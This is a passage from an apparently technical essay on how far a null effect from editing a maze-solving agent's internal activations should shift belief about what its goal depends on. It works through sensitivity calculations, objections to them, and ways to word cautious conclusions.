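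Self-repair, an undiscovered copy and dependence on a cue are also hard to tell apart, and all three remain possible if neither a stronger edit nor a joint edit works. Self-repair can be detected in the outputs of other components. To distinguish a cue from an undiscovered copy, the experimenter can replace a whole layer's activations, then narrow the edit to find which activations affect the behaviour. They can then use mazes in which the location and the cue vary separately to determine which of the two those activations encode.

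### How much a null effect should change a belief

An experiment will show an effect only if the edit changed the agent's representation, nothing overrode the edit, the new value could change the decision, and the measure detected the change. The test's sensitivity is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each conditional on the goal depending on the fact and on the earlier steps having succeeded.

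Let p be the experimenter's initial belief that the goal doesn't depend on the fact, and s the test sensitivity. The experiment may also show an effect when there is no dependence, because of chance or disturbance. If this happens 5% of the time, the belief after a null effect is

0.95p / (0.95p + (1 − s)(1 − p)).

The table compares two invented experiments. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real study.

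| | Weak experiment | Strong experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The edit took | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Nothing overrode it | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| The new value could move the decision | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| The measure detected the change | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Test sensitivity | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Belief in irrelevance after a null effect, starting from 50% | 54% | 82% |
| Belief in irrelevance after a null effect, starting from 20% | 23% | 54% |

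A null effect from the weak experiment hardly changes the belief, because the experiment would produce one 95% of the time if the goal doesn't depend on the fact and 81% of the time if it does.

The calculation also shows which check is most worth improving. In the weak experiment, raising the chance that the edit took effect from 0.60 to 0.95 would raise the final belief from 54% to 58%. Raising the chance that nothing overrode it from 0.40 to 0.90 would raise the final belief to 63%, and doing both would raise it to 76%. Raising the belief from 50% to 95% with a single null effect would require a sensitivity of 0.95, so each of the four chances would have to be about 0.99.

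### The objection that the chances are guesses

If the four chances are guesses, the final belief is a guess too, but the experimenter can sometimes measure the sensitivity instead. Suppose they train 20 small networks to seek cheese, confirm that each one does, and run the whole experiment on all of them. If they find an effect in 16, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. A null effect in the network they want to understand would then raise a 50% belief to somewhere between 68% and 94%. This works only if that network stores and uses the cheese's location in much the same way as the other 20.

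Researchers who can't measure the sensitivity can ask how high it would have to be for a null effect to support the conclusion. To raise the belief that the goal does not depend on the fact from 50% to 75%, it would have to be about 68%. It may be easier to judge whether the checks justify a figure at least that high than to estimate the exact figure.

The critic could also point out that the probabilities depend on one another. Multiplying them is still correct if each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but multiplying overall averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a network is equally likely to be easy or hard to edit. In an easy one, the edit takes hold with probability 0.95 and avoids being overridden with probability 0.95. In a hard one, both probabilities are 0.25. Each averages 0.60, so multiplying the averages gives 0.36, but the real probability of both is (0.95²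 + 0.25²)/2 ≈ 0.48. Multiplying averages can also give too high a figure, for instance if edits strong enough to take hold also trigger more self-repair.

Dependence between results is a bigger problem when an experimenter repeats an edit. If ten null effects from the weak experiment were independent, they would raise the belief that the goal does not depend on the fact from 50% to 84%, slightly more than one strong experiment does. But if an undiscovered copy of the representation overrode the first edit, it will probably override the other nine. Ten null effects are better evidence when the edits are made at different sites and built by different methods.

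I think the objection is right about the final percentage, which no one should report as a measurement. The calculation is still useful for finding the weakest part of an experiment.

### Whether a null edit adds anything to changing the input

A sceptic could argue that a null edit never adds anything to a world-change control. If changing the fact in the input doesn't change the action, the fact doesn't affect the decision, and there was no reason to expect the edit to change the action either. If changing the input does change the action, the fact affects the decision, so a null edit only shows that the edit failed.

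Concluding from a null effect that the goal does not depend on the fact is largely correct when the experimenter can change the fact without changing anything else. Suppose the action doesn't follow the input, so there is only a 5% chance that the new value could change the decision. Even the strong experiment then has a sensitivity of 4%, and a null effect leaves a 50% belief that the goal does not depend on the fact at about 50%. Now suppose the action does follow the input, so the experimenter starts with only a 5% belief that the goal does not depend on the fact. A null effect in the strong experiment raises this to about 20%, and a failed or overridden edit is still the more likely explanation.

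Biologists can use changes in the input in the same way. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs seemed to hunt cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms, although the cutouts shared only the worms' general shape and movement. This suggests that the frogs detect prey using only features that cutouts and worms have in common, unless unnatural objects engage different mechanisms in the frog. Edits that produce unnatural activations can likewise engage different mechanisms in an AI agent.

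A null effect is more informative when changing the input can't separate a fact from its cues, such as the cheese's location from the length of the path to it. If the experimenter thinks the location and the path length are equally likely to explain the mouse's choice, the probability that the location is irrelevant starts at 50% rather than 5%, and a null effect in the strong experiment raises it to 82%. The edit must change the encoded location but not the encoded path length, which the experimenter can check with a probe for each.

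In Yetman's example, Maha picks up her children from school, driving from a starting point she has never used before. Her arrival doesn't show how she found the way. She may have used a map, tried every possible route, or followed a habit of taking every right turn that happens to lead to the school. If someone had secretly altered her map, she would have gone the wrong way only if she was using it. A null effect would be evidence that she wasn't navigating by the map, but it wouldn't show that she didn't want to reach the school. Likewise, a perfect edit of the cheese's encoded location might not affect a mouse that finds cheese by a rule of thumb.

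An edit may also be the most direct test for hidden facts, such as the location of an unseen goal or the top-right corner's association with cheese. These facts have no straightforward world-change control, so the experimenter may most need an edit where its sensitivity is hardest to establish.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show mathematically that there are limits to what researchers can predict about an agent from its behaviour. They assume that the agent chooses what its internal model of the world predicts will be best, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where researchers observed it. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and researchers want to know what it would choose for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one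 level. Two internal models fit everything the researchers have observed. Under one, the first treatment would work for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%, so the researchers can't tell which treatment the system would choose.

Observing the system in more environments narrows the possibilities, and here the researchers could test it on such patients. But they can't learn from its behaviour alone how it believes a patient's outcome would have differed if the patient had belonged to another demographic group. The uncertainty is even greater if the system pursues a stand-in for the outcome the researchers measure. Bellot and colleagues identify what behaviour can't reveal, but they didn't study edits, so their results don't show that edits can reveal it.

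### How to word the conclusion

A null effect comes from particular edits in particular situations, so the conclusion should name both. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version of it, after replacing some of the internal values in both with values from another image. The two networks gave the same answer in 98.4% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A claim that the two networks behave alike would be misleading unless it named the edits.

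The conclusion should also give the smallest effect that the experiment could rule out, the number of independent trials, and the rule for stopping. Asiaee gives a cautious formula for the number of trials needed to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This formula gives 738 trials for estimating how often an edit changes the action, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence. It assumes that the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop when the effect looks small enough, the guarantee no longer holds. Asiaee's simplest method that allows such checking would need about 4,200 trials. In the paper's experiments, another method, which accounts for the variability of the results, needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than the simplest one. As Asiaee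 acknowledges, a precise estimate doesn't show that the experimenter chose the right measure or correctly identified the causes of the behaviour.

An experimenter working on the maze network might write, to take an invented example: "In 400 mazes with the cheese at least ten squares from the corner, we replaced the 11 cheese-tracking channels with activations that encoded cheese down the other branch. The rate at which this changed the mouse's turn at the fork was less than 10 percentage points above the rate for the same-value control. Moving the real cheese changed the turn in 60% of the same mazes." These results would support the conclusion that the mouse's choice at such forks depends little on the cheese's location as those 11 channels encode it. They would not show that the mouse ignores the cheese, since moving the real cheese often changed its turn.

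If moving the real cheese had also made no difference, the experimenter could conclude that the cheese's location has little influence on the mouse's choice at that distance from the corner. A claim about the goal would need similar results with the cheese near the corner and in other kinds of maze. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patching with deletion, control patches and families of inputs held out from the original analysis, because the result of a single patch may hold only locally. If all of these agreed, the experimenter could write: "In every kind of maze we tested, neither moving the cheese nor editing its encoded location changed how often the mouse chose each turn by more than 10 percentage points. This is what we would expect if its goal does not depend on where the cheese is." They should also list the sites and kinds of maze they left out, so that readers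 know where the tests could have missed a dependence.
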